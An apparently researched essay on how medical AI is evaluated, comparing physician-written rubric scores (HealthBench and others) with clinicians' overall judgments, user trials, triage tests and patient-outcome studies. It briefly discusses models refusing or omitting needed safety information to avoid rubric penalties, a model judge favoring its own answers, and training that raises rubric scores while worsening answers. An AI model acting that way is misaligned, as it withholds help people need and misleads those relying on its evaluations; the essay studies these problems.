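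Negative criteria may also separate models better than positive criteria do. In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues scored wanted and unwanted behaviors separately in 48,540 simulated conversations with ten models. The best and worst models were 15.9 points apart on showing wanted behaviors and 38.6 points apart on avoiding unwanted ones. The test covers learning and privacy as well as emotional support, so the difference between these two gaps may be smaller for mental health alone.

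A model can avoid penalties by saying very little, but avoiding a penalty earns no points. In the sertraline example, a reply that only expresses sympathy and refers the woman to her doctor meets none of the five criteria and scores zero. A reply that meets all three positive criteria but also lectures her earns 9 of 15 points, or 0.60. The first reply would outscore only one that loses more points than it gains, such as a reply that explains the withdrawal symptoms but lectures her and does nothing else (−0.07).

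This is consistent with the results in HealthBench-Psych, where the conversations that Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5 refused scored near or below zero. An empty reply can score below zero if a penalty applies to an omission, like the sample criterion "fails to give the user accurate information". Physicians can therefore also penalize excessive caution, as in the invented penalty for sending the woman to emergency services.

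Penalties can still make a model leave out useful content when the grader's verdict is hard to predict. Explaining the withdrawal symptoms earns 5 points, but the grader might call the explanation a lecture and deduct 6. Including it raises the expected score if the chance of a deduction is below 5/6. With a 10-point penalty, the chance would have to be below 1/2. A model trained on the harsher rubric might learn to drop the explanation, even though the woman needs that safety information. Large penalties are therefore safest for behavior that a grader can recognize reliably, such as giving instructions for self-harm.

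They also have no effect if the grader misses the harm, as the model judges in *CounselBench* often did. Describing the harmful behavior explicitly may help. In ImpactBench, where each metric describes an observable behavior, the majority of experts agreed with the model judge in 83.3% of the cases they reviewed.

A single total score makes it hard to tell a cautious model from a helpful one that sometimes does harm. In mpathic's benchmark, trained clinicians recorded both helpful and harmful behaviors in the same response, according to GeekWire. On suicide risk, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best combined result, while GPT-5.2 stood out for consistently avoiding harmful responses. OpenAI could report points earned and points lost separately for MentalHealthBench without regrading any replies.

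## Rubric scores beside clinicians' overall judgments

Before OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Clinicians in April 2026, physician advisors tested it in 6,924 conversations during their daily work. They rated 99.6% of its responses safe and accurate, according to OpenAI's announcement, quoted by TechTarget. At launch, OpenAI also reported that the product scored 59.0 on HealthBench Professional.

Both figures can be true, partly because they come from different conversations. The advisors tried whatever came up at work, and much of that was presumably routine. For HealthBench Professional, OpenAI favored conversations that were difficult for its models.

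The standards also differ, because an advisor decides whether an answer is acceptable, while a rubric score measures how much of a list the answer covers. Suppose a doctor asks what dose of an antibiotic to give a patient with kidney disease, and the answer gives the correct reduced dose but doesn't mention rechecking the patient's kidney function. An advisor would call this safe and accurate. But if the rubric has two criteria worth equal points, one for the dose and one for the recheck, the answer scores 50%.

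Neither figure can replace the other, because a rubric score of 59 doesn't mean that 41% of the answers were bad, and a test that nearly every answer passes can't help anyone choose between two good models. If the advisors rated one response per conversation, the 99.6% figure also means that they considered about 28 responses unsafe or inaccurate.

### Two standards for the same answers

The two standards also give different results when applied to the same answers. Agnoli and colleagues entered 3,611 HealthBench questions into Google and had GPT-4.1 grade the AI Overviews, the summaries Google shows above its search results. Some of the physicians' criteria are general, such as whether the answer is free of factual errors, while others name a particular fact or mistake.

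| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Share of all available points | 38.2% |
| Share of points for accuracy | 54.2% |
| Share of points for completeness | 21.6% |
| Share of points on the consensus criteria | 84.2% |
| Overviews that passed the general check for factual errors | 93.4% |
| Emergency questions with a suitably urgent referral | 94.9% |
| Overviews containing a specific error that a physician had listed | 22.2% |

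Each rate covers only the questions whose rubric had the relevant criterion. The overviews did well by the general standards but earned less than 40% of the available points, mostly because they left things out. Even for accuracy, 89% of the lost points were for missing content and 11% for stated errors. The overviews averaged 283 words, and longer ones tended to score slightly higher.

The last row of the table is a reason to be cautious about the 99.6%. Physicians listed a specific inaccurate or harmful claim to avoid in 2,065 of the rubrics, and more than one in five of the overviews graded with those rubrics made such a claim. One example is advice to check blood levels every two weeks for a drug that could become toxic within days. Of the overviews that passed the general check, 28% still contained an error of this kind. GPT-4.1 did both checks, and a physician might have noticed more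 of the errors without a list. But an advisor who reads an answer between patients could also miss a mistake that a rubric would have helped them catch.

Agnoli and colleagues also compared the rubric scores with the quality of the overviews' citations. They estimate that the cited pages supported only 56.7% of the statements that cited them. One overview told a parent to keep a child awake after a bump on the head, though none of its sources gave that advice. The rubric scores had almost no correlation (0.01) with how well the sources supported the text, and overviews without any sources scored about the same as the rest. A clinician who followed the links might well have rated some of these answers lower, but the study didn't collect such ratings, so it doesn't compare rubric scores with clinicians' overall judgment.

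### Two physician panels and two rankings

Physicians rated Google's AI Overviews in a study that *Nature Medicine* published in June 2026. The study began as a preprint by Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks*. It compared three general models with OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, two tools built for clinicians. The general models scored higher on a mix of exam questions and HealthBench conversations.

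The preprint had no physician review. According to the journal's *Peer Review File* (2026), one reviewer objected that OpenAI had developed the benchmark, the grader and one of the best-scoring models. The researchers replaced the grader, GPT-4.1, with three models from different companies that judged each criterion by majority vote. They also had 12 US physicians rate answers to 100 real questions without knowing which system had written each answer. Clinicians had put these questions to a version of GPT at NYU Langone, a hospital system in New York.

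The physicians rated correctness, completeness, safety and clarity from 1 to 4. The averages were:

| System | Mean physician rating |
|---|---|
| Gemini | 3.62 |
| GPT | 3.54 |
| Claude | 3.52 |
| Google AI Overview | 3.27 |
| OpenEvidence | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 3.17 |

The physicians' ratings agreed with the HealthBench scores on the main result, that general models did better than clinical tools. All 12 physicians ranked the general models higher. The differences in ratings among the general models, and among the clinical tools, were not statistically significant, so the ratings can't confirm or contradict the HealthBench order within either group.

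But the physicians rated different answers from the ones scored with the rubrics. According to TechTarget, the rubrics were applied to 500 HealthBench conversations, and the physicians rated answers to the 100 hospital questions. The same kind of system therefore did better on two separate tests, but the results can't show whether the answers with the highest rubric scores were the ones physicians liked best.

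The physicians also rated every system highly. Even AI Overviews' rating, 3.27, was about three-quarters of the way up the scale, whereas the overviews earned 38% of the rubric points in Agnoli and colleagues' study. The questions were different and the overviews may have changed between the studies, but the contrast resembles the one between 99.6% and 59.0. The physicians found no significant difference between the systems in harmful content or invented facts.

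The *Journal of Medical Internet Research* reported a statement from UpToDate that criticized the study's "limited, non-reproducible sample" and its reference standard. One hundred questions from a single hospital system is a narrow sample, and they came from people who had chosen to ask GPT.

A larger study had the opposite result. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) had 149 US physicians compare answers in pairs. The questions were 620 real queries that physicians had put to OpenEvidence and 187 from HealthBench. Each physician saw questions from their own specialty and didn't know which systems had written the answers. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which physicians preferred each system's answer, minus the percentage in which they preferred the other answer.

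| System | Accuracy, real queries | Clinical usefulness, real queries | Accuracy, HealthBench questions | Clinical usefulness, HealthBench questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenEvidence | +24.7 | +29.6 | +14.1 | +24.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −2.1 | +3.5 | −2.9 | −2.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | −1.5 | −13.7 | −9.1 | −22.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | −21.1 | −19.4 | −8.0 | −8.9 |

OpenEvidence also won on completeness, source quality and how easy its answers were to verify. The HealthBench columns matter most because OpenEvidence had scored below the general models on HealthBench's rubrics. *DR. INFO at the Point of Care* (2026), a paper about a competing product, also reports a lower HealthBench score for OpenEvidence (0.49) than for DR. INFO (0.72).

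The two results don't directly show that rubrics and physicians disagree, because Feng and colleagues didn't score their answers with the HealthBench rubrics. They also used newer versions of the general models and accessed OpenEvidence through a programming interface, while the *Nature Medicine* team had typed questions into its website. OpenEvidence may simply have improved. The physicians also judged which answer would be more useful in clinical care, while HealthBench rubrics reward answers that suit the user, who is often a patient or a parent. A technical answer with good references could be useful to a cardiologist but lose points because a patient might not understand its vocabulary.

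OpenEvidence's lead may also be smaller than it appears. The company helped plan the data collection, ran the survey and paid the physicians, although the researchers have no affiliation with it and analyzed the results without knowing which system was which. Only 1.8% of the 12,000 physicians contacted responded. OpenEvidence won clearly both among physicians who had accounts with it and among those who didn't, but account holders favored it more strongly on accuracy (+33.8 versus +22.6), perhaps because they were used to its style.

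Each study took its real questions from a product it was testing or a closely related one. General models won on questions that clinicians had put to GPT, and OpenEvidence won on questions from its own users. People may bring different kinds of questions to each tool, but that could explain only part of the difference in results, since OpenEvidence also won on HealthBench questions and GPT wasn't the highest-rated system at NYU. Feng and colleagues add that the 12 NYU physicians rated each answer separately, and that the answers weren't known to be matched to their specialties.

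Length affected clinicians' overall judgments too. GPT-5.5 usually wrote the shorter answer in a pair. It lost heavily on completeness when its answer was shorter (−41.4) and won when its answer was longer (+29.2). Length also influenced accuracy ratings. The longer answers may have been better, but physicians' preferences can still have the same length problem that led OpenAI to adjust HealthBench scores.

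The choices were also noisy. When two physicians compared the same pair of answers, their ratings were within one step of each other on a five-point scale about three-quarters of the time. Agreement beyond chance was low to moderate, with a kappa between 0.23 and 0.38 on most dimensions. (Kappa is 0 when raters agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 when they always agree.)

Feng and colleagues got worse results when they replaced the physicians with language models, having GPT-5.5, Gemini and Claude judge the same pairs without a rubric. The models generally agreed with the physicians about which system was best but not about the order of the others. GPT-5.5 favored its own answers so much that its rankings tended to be the reverse of the physicians'. Combining the three models' judgments didn't help. So even if clinicians' overall judgment is the better standard, a developer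 can't obtain it cheaply by asking a model instead.

### Ratings and rubrics for the same consultations

Google DeepMind's *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice* (Shah, Gusdorf and colleagues, 2026) used both methods on the same consultations. It tested the company's *AI co-clinician*, an assistant that talks with patients by video. Ten resident physicians played patients in 20 scenarios and completed 120 consultations, 30 each with primary care physicians, AI co-clinician, a simpler version of it, and OpenAI's GPT-Realtime.

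Immediately after each consultation, the resident scored it using a rubric written for that case and a set of 14 general ratings. The rubric items were scored from 0 to 2 and included whether the doctor had asked a patient with back pain about fever and intravenous drug use. The general ratings ran from 1 to 5 and included how sensible the management plan was. Each general rating covered one aspect of the consultation, so it wasn't quite an overall judgment, but the resident had to make it without a list of case-specific requirements.

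Both methods put the physicians first, AI co-clinician second and GPT-Realtime well behind. They differed on how close AI co-clinician came to the physicians:

| Measure | Type | Physicians | AI co-clinician |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnoses considered | General rating | 84% | 73% |
| Management plan | General rating | 90% | 82% |
| Deciding how urgently the patient needs care | Case rubric | 92% | 92% |
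| Treatment steps | Case rubric | 88% | 69% |
| Checking for warning signs | Case rubric | 87% | 67% |
| Physical examination | Case rubric | 73% | 51% |

In the general ratings, AI co-clinician's plans scored less than half a point below the physicians' on the five-point scale, but the rubric showed that it left out treatment steps and questions about warning signs more often than they did. In the depression case, for example, it did not properly screen the patient for self-harm. It remained articulate and professional throughout, which may have made such omissions easy to overlook.

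Some omissions are more serious than others. AI co-clinician insisted that a patient with unstable angina, a dangerous form of chest pain, go to the emergency room, but it didn't name the tests that should follow. Shah and colleagues count this as a failure, though a doctor who knows that the hospital will order those tests might disagree. The study's rubrics therefore identify real gaps in safety, but they also include judgments about what a patient needs to hear.

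To check reliability, the researchers had two residents each act out the same ten scenarios, then calculated how similarly the residents' scores ranked the physicians, AI co-clinician and GPT-Realtime. A result of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relationship, and a negative number means the orders tended to be reversed.

| What the residents scored | Type | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Total score | Case rubric | 0.92 |
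| History taking | Case rubric | 0.88 |
| Communication and counseling | Case rubric | 0.61 |
| Urgency of care | Case rubric | 0.55 |
| Diagnoses considered | General rating | 0.71 |
| Management plan | General rating | 0.64 |
| Empathy | General rating | 0.44 |
| Clarity of explanations | General rating | 0.14 |
| Response to the patient's concerns | General rating | −0.06 |

Raters agreed most on the rubric's total, but the total adds up dozens of items, so it should be steadier than any single rating. On medical content, they agreed about as well on general ratings as on the rubric's separate parts. The rubric's main advantage was in communication, where its agreement score of 0.61 was higher than that of every general rating of communication. This supports the argument for breaking mental health conversations into specific behaviors, although agreement on whether a doctor did something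 doesn't establish that it helped the patient.

Each resident scored their own consultation rather than a shared recording, so some of the disagreement may reflect a real difference in what the doctor or the system did. The residents could also tell when they were talking to a human physician. Because the same person completed both forms, as in most of the examination studies, the two methods may look more alike than they would with separate raters.

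### Agreement on the criteria or on the answer

Several developers report that their rubrics match experts' judgments, but "judgment" can mean different things. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested Google's RubricsTree, a collection of more than 100 yes-or-no criteria for assistants that use people's health data. A model selects the criteria relevant to each question, and the score is their weighted average. They compared RubricsTree with an earlier Google method in which a model applies broad principles, using six experts' scores as the reference.

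| Agreement with the experts | RubricsTree | Broad principles |
|---|---|---|
| Scores for whole answers (intraclass correlation) | 0.876 | 0.291 |
| Verdicts on single items (kappa) | 0.787 | 0.431 |

Both measures approach 1 as the model and the experts agree more closely. Kappa rose most for action plans (from 0.364 to 0.806) and for questions about a user's health data, where RubricsTree matched the experts perfectly.

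However, the kappa measures agreement on individual criteria, so it can't show whether the criteria together lead to the overall judgment an expert would have reached without them.

The evidence from *LiveMedBench* (Yan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) has a similar weakness. The paper reports that, on 50 cases, its rubric grader matched two physicians much better than a model that gave each answer an overall rating. But the physicians also marked the answers against the rubric, which gives the rubric grader an advantage over a model that never saw it. A fairer test would compare both models with physicians who judged the answers before reading the rubric.

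Experts and a model can rank texts similarly on the same broad scale and still give them very different scores. For *MedProbeBench* (2026), a test of how well AI systems write medical guidelines, three senior medical experts and GPT-4.1 scored the same 40 texts from 0 to 10 on four dimensions. Their rankings correlated at 0.754, but their scores differed by an average of 2.21 points, with the experts generally more generous. Changing the grader would leave the systems in much the same order, but a text that GPT-4.1 scored 6 might get an 8 from the experts and so meet a rule such as "8 out of 10 is good enough for use."

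### Starting from the physicians' choice

A rubric could also be built to explain an overall judgment that physicians have already made. Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *ClinAlign* with 7,034 medical questions that people had asked chatbots, each with two answers. Three physicians independently chose the better answer to each question, and the majority decided.

All three agreed on 55.2% of the questions and split two to one on the rest, with a kappa of 0.47. Physicians' agreement on single HealthBench criteria is about 0.36 after a similar correction for chance. The two tasks are too different for a close comparison, since some pairs of answers may have had an obvious winner, but it isn't safe to assume that physicians always agree more about a criterion than about which answer is better.

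The physicians matched the original users' choices 60% to 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Patients and doctors often seem to want different things from an answer. In benchmarks with lay users, scores from a rubric that perfectly reproduced physicians' preferences could still fail to reflect what helps the person who asked.

To turn the choices into rubrics, Lyu and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 the question, both answers and the physicians' preference, and had it draft 7 to 20 criteria. A physician then marked incorrect or vague items and noted anything important that was missing. A second physician checked the revision, and the rubric was final only when both approved it. Three-quarters of the rubrics needed one round, 15.4% needed two and 9.3% needed three.

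Unlike physicians writing HealthBench rubrics, these reviewers could see two real answers and which one their colleagues had preferred. Suppose the colleagues rejected an answer about a child's fever because its most urgent advice came in the last paragraph. A reviewer could see that the draft rubric gave both answers full marks for the advice and add a criterion for putting it first, so that an answer with the same flaw would lose points in the next test.

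However, a criterion that explains a choice between two answers may not suit a third that fails in a new way. Two physicians had to approve each rubric, but approval didn't depend on whether the preferred answer scored higher. The physicians also worked quickly, spending 632 hours in total, or about five and a half minutes per question, while each ClinConsensus case took at least eight hours. Five minutes may be enough to remove a bad criterion, but it leaves little time to look up a guideline.

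Lyu and colleagues then used the rubrics to train a 4-billion-parameter model, and its HealthBench Hard score rose from 5.2% to 22.9%. Criteria built from physicians' choices thus overlap with what HealthBench rewards. The overlap may come from the features physicians prefer or from the additive form both sets of rubrics share. The gain alone doesn't show which, since training can raise a rubric score while making answers worse.

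### The missing comparison

None of these studies scored answers with physician-written rubrics and also had other clinicians, who hadn't seen the rubrics, judge each one as a whole. Shah and colleagues came closest, but their residents filled in both forms themselves, for live consultations instead of written answers.

Two methods can rank models the same way and still disagree about most individual answers. If clinicians and rubrics each prefer model X's answer over model Y's on 60 of 100 questions, both rank X first. But they could agree on as few as 20 questions, if the rubrics favored X on all 40 where the clinicians favored Y. That might not matter to someone who only wants to pick a model. A developer who used the rubrics to decide which answers to reward in training would, in that case, reward the answer clinicians liked less on 80 of the 100 questions.

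Much of the material for a direct test already exists. Feng and colleagues collected 389 physician comparisons of answers to HealthBench questions, and OpenAI has published the rubrics for those questions. A grader could use the rubrics to score both answers in each pair, and researchers could count how often physicians preferred the higher-scoring answer. A few hundred comparisons should be enough to distinguish 60% agreement from the 50% expected by chance.

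In *ClinAlign*, any two physicians chose the same answer about 70% of the time, so a rubric that reached 70% on such a test would predict a physician's choice about as well as a colleague could. That makes 70% a better target than 100%. Researchers would also need to repeat the test with pairs of answers that are similar in length. Otherwise, the rubric and the physicians might agree mainly because both tend to favor the longer answer.

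## What happens after the answer: users and patient outcomes

Suppose a model answers the first chest-pain question well and tells the family to call an ambulance. The father may still refuse to go, or the relative may decide to wait until morning. Another relative might ask only about indigestion and never mention the chest pain. None of this changes a HealthBench score, because the benchmark supplies a fixed conversation and grades one reply. Physicians who judge whole answers don't see what users do or leave out either.

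### The same models with and without users

*New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (Bean, Rocher and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomized trial at the University of Oxford that shows how much the results depend on the user. The researchers recruited 1,298 people to represent UK adults and asked them what might be wrong and what to do in medical scenarios that doctors had developed, such as a young man with a severe headache after a night out. Some participants used a language model, while a control group relied on other sources, such as online searches, or on their own judgment.

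*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, 2026) reports that models tested alone identified the right condition in 94.9% of scenarios. Participants using the same models identified it in fewer than 34.5%. Only 43% of participants using the models chose the right next step, Riddle (2026) reported for NPR in *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn*. Overall, people with a model made no better decisions than the control group.

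Participants often didn't know what to tell the model, and small changes in wording led to very different answers. One participant described "the worst headache I've ever had", and the model told them to go to the emergency room. Another described the same scenario without that phrase, and the model recommended taking aspirin and staying home, although the condition was life-threatening. The models also mixed good and bad suggestions, which users struggled to tell apart.

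A hypothetical example shows how these problems combine. Suppose a model is right 95% of the time when it has the key facts and always wrong without them. If users supply those facts in 60% of conversations and accept the right suggestion 60% of the time, they end up with the right answer in about 34% of cases. Raising the model's accuracy to 100% when it has the facts would add less than two percentage points, while getting users to supply the facts in 90% of conversations would add about 17.

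OpenAI told NPR that the trial used an older version of ChatGPT and that the company had since addressed some of the concerns. Newer models may well ask more questions, but only a repeat of the trial could show how much this helps. Robert Wachter, a doctor at the University of California, San Francisco, told NPR that a chatbot's advice is still substantially better than none. The trial doesn't contradict this, because people in the control group could search online rather than going without advice.

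*Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, a smaller randomized study, compared ChatGPT with Ada, a symptom-checking app. People chose the right level of care more often after using Ada (64.5%, up from 53.2%) but not after using ChatGPT (54.2%, compared with 54.8% before). Ada takes users through a series of questions, so they don't have to work out what to mention, which may explain some of the difference. But when participants were wrong at first and Ada's advice was correct, they switched to the correct decision only 37% of the time.

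### What the model asks first

Hua and colleagues argue that most tests start too late, after somebody has turned a vague complaint into a clear clinical problem. They wrote four cases that each begin with a short, incomplete message. In one, the patient is vomiting and suspects food poisoning. The patient later mentions having diabetes and skipping insulin, which raises the possibility of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous buildup of acid in the blood.

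Three models replied to each case. In 9 of the 12 first replies, the model gave self-care advice before the patient had answered any questions. None of the models asked the vomiting patient about chronic illness or regular medication. The models were more careful with the patient whose first message was "chest hurt", presumably because it sounded alarming.

The researchers then told the models to ask a few questions before giving advice. All 12 first replies did so, but only one model asked the vomiting patient about illness or medication. The demonstration was small, with one run per case, and the scoring largely checked for behaviors the instruction had requested. It is better evidence that an instruction can make models ask questions before advising than that it makes their advice safer.

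The order of information in an answer can matter to a patient even when it doesn't affect the rubric score. A reply that gives a page of advice about food poisoning and ends by asking about medical conditions would meet a criterion for asking about them, but a sick person who stops reading halfway would never see the question.

### Emergencies in ChatGPT Health

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, on January 7, 2026. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested it within days in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. *Triage* means deciding how urgently someone needs care, and *under-triage* means recommending less urgent care than the person needs.

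The researchers wrote 30 scenarios, each with and without objective findings such as laboratory results. They tested every version under 16 conditions, which varied details such as the patient's race and whether a friend had called the symptoms harmless. This produced 960 responses. For half of the cases, three physicians had agreed on a single correct level of urgency:

| Correct advice | Responses | ChatGPT Health correct |
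|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 128 | 35.2% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 128 | 93.0% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 160 | 76.9% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 64 | 48.4% |

ChatGPT Health recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours in the other 33 responses to emergency cases (51.6%). It also recommended a doctor's visit for 64.8% of the cases that patients could have monitored at home, but sent none of them to the emergency department.

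The 51.6% figure for emergencies comes from only two illnesses, asthma and diabetic ketoacidosis, and asthma accounts for 28 of the 33 errors. It is a poor estimate of how often ChatGPT Health would miss emergencies in general. In a separate set of 128 responses about textbook emergencies, such as stroke and anaphylaxis, ChatGPT Health never under-triaged. The researchers think it struggles more specifically to recognize patients who seem stable but could soon get much worse.

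OpenAI had reported an error rate of 0.4% for GPT-5 on HealthBench's consensus criteria for urgent situations. ChatGPT Health ran on the smaller GPT-5 mini, so the two results don't contradict each other, but they show how much a safety figure can depend on which emergencies a test includes.

The researchers also tested ChatGPT Health on the case of a 27-year-old who had thought about taking a lot of pills. It showed a crisis-line banner in all 16 responses when the message described only symptoms and history, but in none of the 16 when the message also included normal laboratory results. The banner is part of the product rather than the model's reply, so a benchmark that tests the model directly wouldn't detect this failure.

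### How the answer format changes the result

OpenAI objected that the test didn't reflect how people use ChatGPT Health. A spokesperson told DHInsights that the company designed the product for conversations in which users add information by answering follow-up questions. In the test, ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four levels from a single message. Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that their clear, complete descriptions made the task easier, since real users leave out symptoms.

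Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, tested how much the format matters. They couldn't access ChatGPT Health in their region, so they gave the same cases to six other models. They used either the original wording or a version closer to how a patient writes, and asked for either a letter or an answer in the model's own words. This is how often the models under-triaged the four emergency vignettes:

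| Wording of the case | Answer as a letter | Answer in free text |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 16.7% | 35.4% |
| Patient's style | 20.8% | 50.0% |

With the patient's wording, changing only the format of the answer raised the rate from about 21% to 50%. The free-text answers typically told patients to get seen the same day, and to go to the emergency department if, for example, a home blood test was high. Two language models assigned each answer to one of the four levels and counted this advice as "within 24–48 hours". When the answer had to be a letter, it was usually the one for the emergency department.

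Free text looked better in an earlier experiment with a different description of asthma. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in all 25 runs when it could answer freely, but chose the letter for emergency care in only 4 of 25 when it had to pick a letter. The models may really give different advice in different formats, so the researchers don't claim that the format alone explains the errors.

A physician who checked some of the answers also doubted that the asthma patient needed to go to the emergency department immediately, but Ramaswamy and colleagues say no experienced clinician would delay. Emergency referrals were among the topics HealthBench physicians disagreed on most.

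A rubric can handle conditional advice better than a four-letter scale because it can have separate criteria for telling the patient to be seen today and for listing the signs that make the problem an emergency. But it can't credit what the model would have done after the patient's next message. Fraile Navarro and colleagues therefore want tests in which the researchers write the patient's answers in advance. Hua and colleagues point out that with a fixed script, the model gets the decisive facts even if it never asks for them. Releasing each fact only when the model asks a relevant question would solve both problems, though someone would still have to decide which questions are relevant.

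Even a realistic conversation wouldn't show what people do afterwards. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review, cites a study in which 53% of patients whose cases the tool classified as emergencies had no emergency department visit within 48 hours. Some may have gone elsewhere or not needed emergency care, but others may have ignored the advice.

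### Fewer errors at Penda Health

A model can also advise a clinician, who then decides what to do. Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, built AI Consult, a tool that uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check clinicians' work during a visit. It shows green when it finds no concern, yellow for a moderate concern, and red for a safety problem that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing. Researchers from Penda, OpenAI and the Nairobi county government compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without the tool (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*).

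Independent physicians reviewed records of the visits for errors. Clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, or one fewer diagnostic error for every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error for every 14. They also made 32% fewer errors in taking the patient's history. Some of this improvement may reflect better records rather than better care, because the tool prompted clinicians to fill in missing information and the reviewers relied on the clinicians' notes.

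Patients' own reports showed no clear benefit. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. The researchers found no case in which the tool's advice had actively caused harm.

Language-model reviews of the visits showed a larger benefit than the physicians' reviews did. Treatment errors fell by 22% in GPT-4.1's ratings and by 13% in the physicians'. Because GPT-4.1 is also the standard HealthBench grader, this gap is a reason to be careful about using its ratings to estimate benefits in a clinic.

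Much of the tool's success depended on things a rubric doesn't measure. In an earlier version, clinicians had to request feedback. They used it in only about 60% of visits and often ignored correct advice. Penda then tried checking the record when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to change. Too many warnings would also have led clinicians to ignore them. Penda chose GPT-4o, which scored only 32% on HealthBench, partly for its speed.

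### A randomized trial of patient outcomes

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a randomized trial in 16 Kenyan facilities. The researchers assigned 103 clinicians to work with or without help from a language model and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Experts then judged whether each patient's treatment had failed within 14 days.

Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the model's help and 2.0% of the others. After statistical adjustment, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the model, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The researchers concluded that the help was safe, didn't reduce treatment failure, and probably had a modest benefit at most.

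This result is compatible with the vignette study by Mwaniki and colleagues, in which Kenyan physicians rated models' answers above doctors' on nine of eleven qualities. Most primary care patients recover within two weeks anyway, and many errors don't affect whether they do. For example, AI Consult helped one clinician remove an unnecessary antibiotic, which is better care even if the patient would have recovered just as quickly with it.

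Benefits are also hard to detect when failures are rare. A trial would need about 32,000 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the failure rate from 2.0% to 1.7%, which is roughly the same relative reduction as Penda had in diagnostic errors. That is nearly seven times as many patients as the Kenyan trial had, and the number rises further because patients who share a clinician tend to have similar outcomes.

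### The case for judging medical AI by outcomes

Kaul and Khurshid argue that medical AI is repeating two mistakes that medicine tried to correct in the 1990s. Doctors had relied too much on individual experts' opinions, and researchers on *surrogate endpoints*, measurements that stand in for what patients care about. A drug might improve a blood test result without preventing any deaths. A rubric score has both problems because experts decide what earns points and the score stands in for the patient's health.

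Existing tests rarely use patient outcomes. Of the 4,609 clinical evaluations of language models covered in one review, 789 concerned treatment, at least nominally. Of those 789, 89% used guidelines or human opinion as the correct answer. Only 16 of the 4,609 were reusable benchmarks about treatment based on what had happened to real patients.

Most HealthBench Professional criteria match guidelines, but a match isn't evidence that the advice helps a particular patient. Guidelines set general standards, can take years to write, and can't cover every combination of illnesses. Expert expectations can also be wrong. Kaul and Khurshid cite screening for breast, prostate and lung cancer, which randomized trials found less worthwhile than expected. A physician writing a rubric before those trials might reasonably have given points for recommending screening.

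The researchers' most detailed example concerns a 28-year-old woman with repeated pancreatitis. After finding a variant in a gene linked to cystic fibrosis, her doctors tried ivacaftor, a cystic fibrosis drug, and the pancreatitis went away. The researchers turned the case into a multiple-choice question and had Google's Gemini check the answers against the drug's official label, as one existing benchmark does. Gemini accepted "ineffective" as correct. When the researchers also gave Gemini the published case report, it chose "effective, with low certainty".

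One patient's recovery doesn't prove that a drug worked. But a drug label lists only approved uses, and the drug may or may not work for others. A benchmark that treats the label as complete would penalize an answer that reflects the evidence better than the label does.

Kaul and Khurshid propose testing whether models can predict the results of completed randomized trials. This would avoid the cost and risk of new experiments on patients. But it would test knowledge of treatments and wouldn't show whether somebody with a headache tells the chatbot enough to get useful advice.

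### Using a rubric as an earlier filter

Nobody can run an outcome trial for every new model. The Kenyan trial finished enrolling patients in July 2025, and OpenAI has since released all seven models in the earlier table of adjusted HealthBench scores. By the time researchers publish a trial, the developer can say that they tested an old version, as OpenAI did about the Oxford study. However, developers can score a new model against a rubric before any patient uses it, and reject it if it tells people to wait out chest pain.

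A filter has to reject models that would do worse in use and let through few that would cause harm, but it doesn't have to predict exactly how much patients will benefit. Researchers could test this by repeating the Oxford trial with, say, ten models whose rubric scores differ widely. If participants made better decisions with the higher-scoring models, the scores would be useful for choosing which models to test further. The trial should include models that failed the rubric, to show whether it rejects useful ones. For example, a minimum HealthBench score of 50% would have excluded GPT-4o, the model behind the reduction in errors at Penda.

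Smaller experiments could test individual criteria. Researchers could show participants the same answer with the emergency advice either at the top or at the bottom and ask what they would do. If many more people said they would go to the hospital when the advice came first, the rubric should give points for putting it there.

The most direct test would randomly assign clinicians who already use such a tool to one of two models with very different rubric scores, then compare the clinicians' errors and their patients' outcomes. Penda could run this test because it designed AI Consult to make the underlying model easy to change. It might even be able to include the 64,000 patients from the earlier calculation, since it records more than 1,000 visits a day, or about 64,000 in two months, though following up the patients would take much more work.
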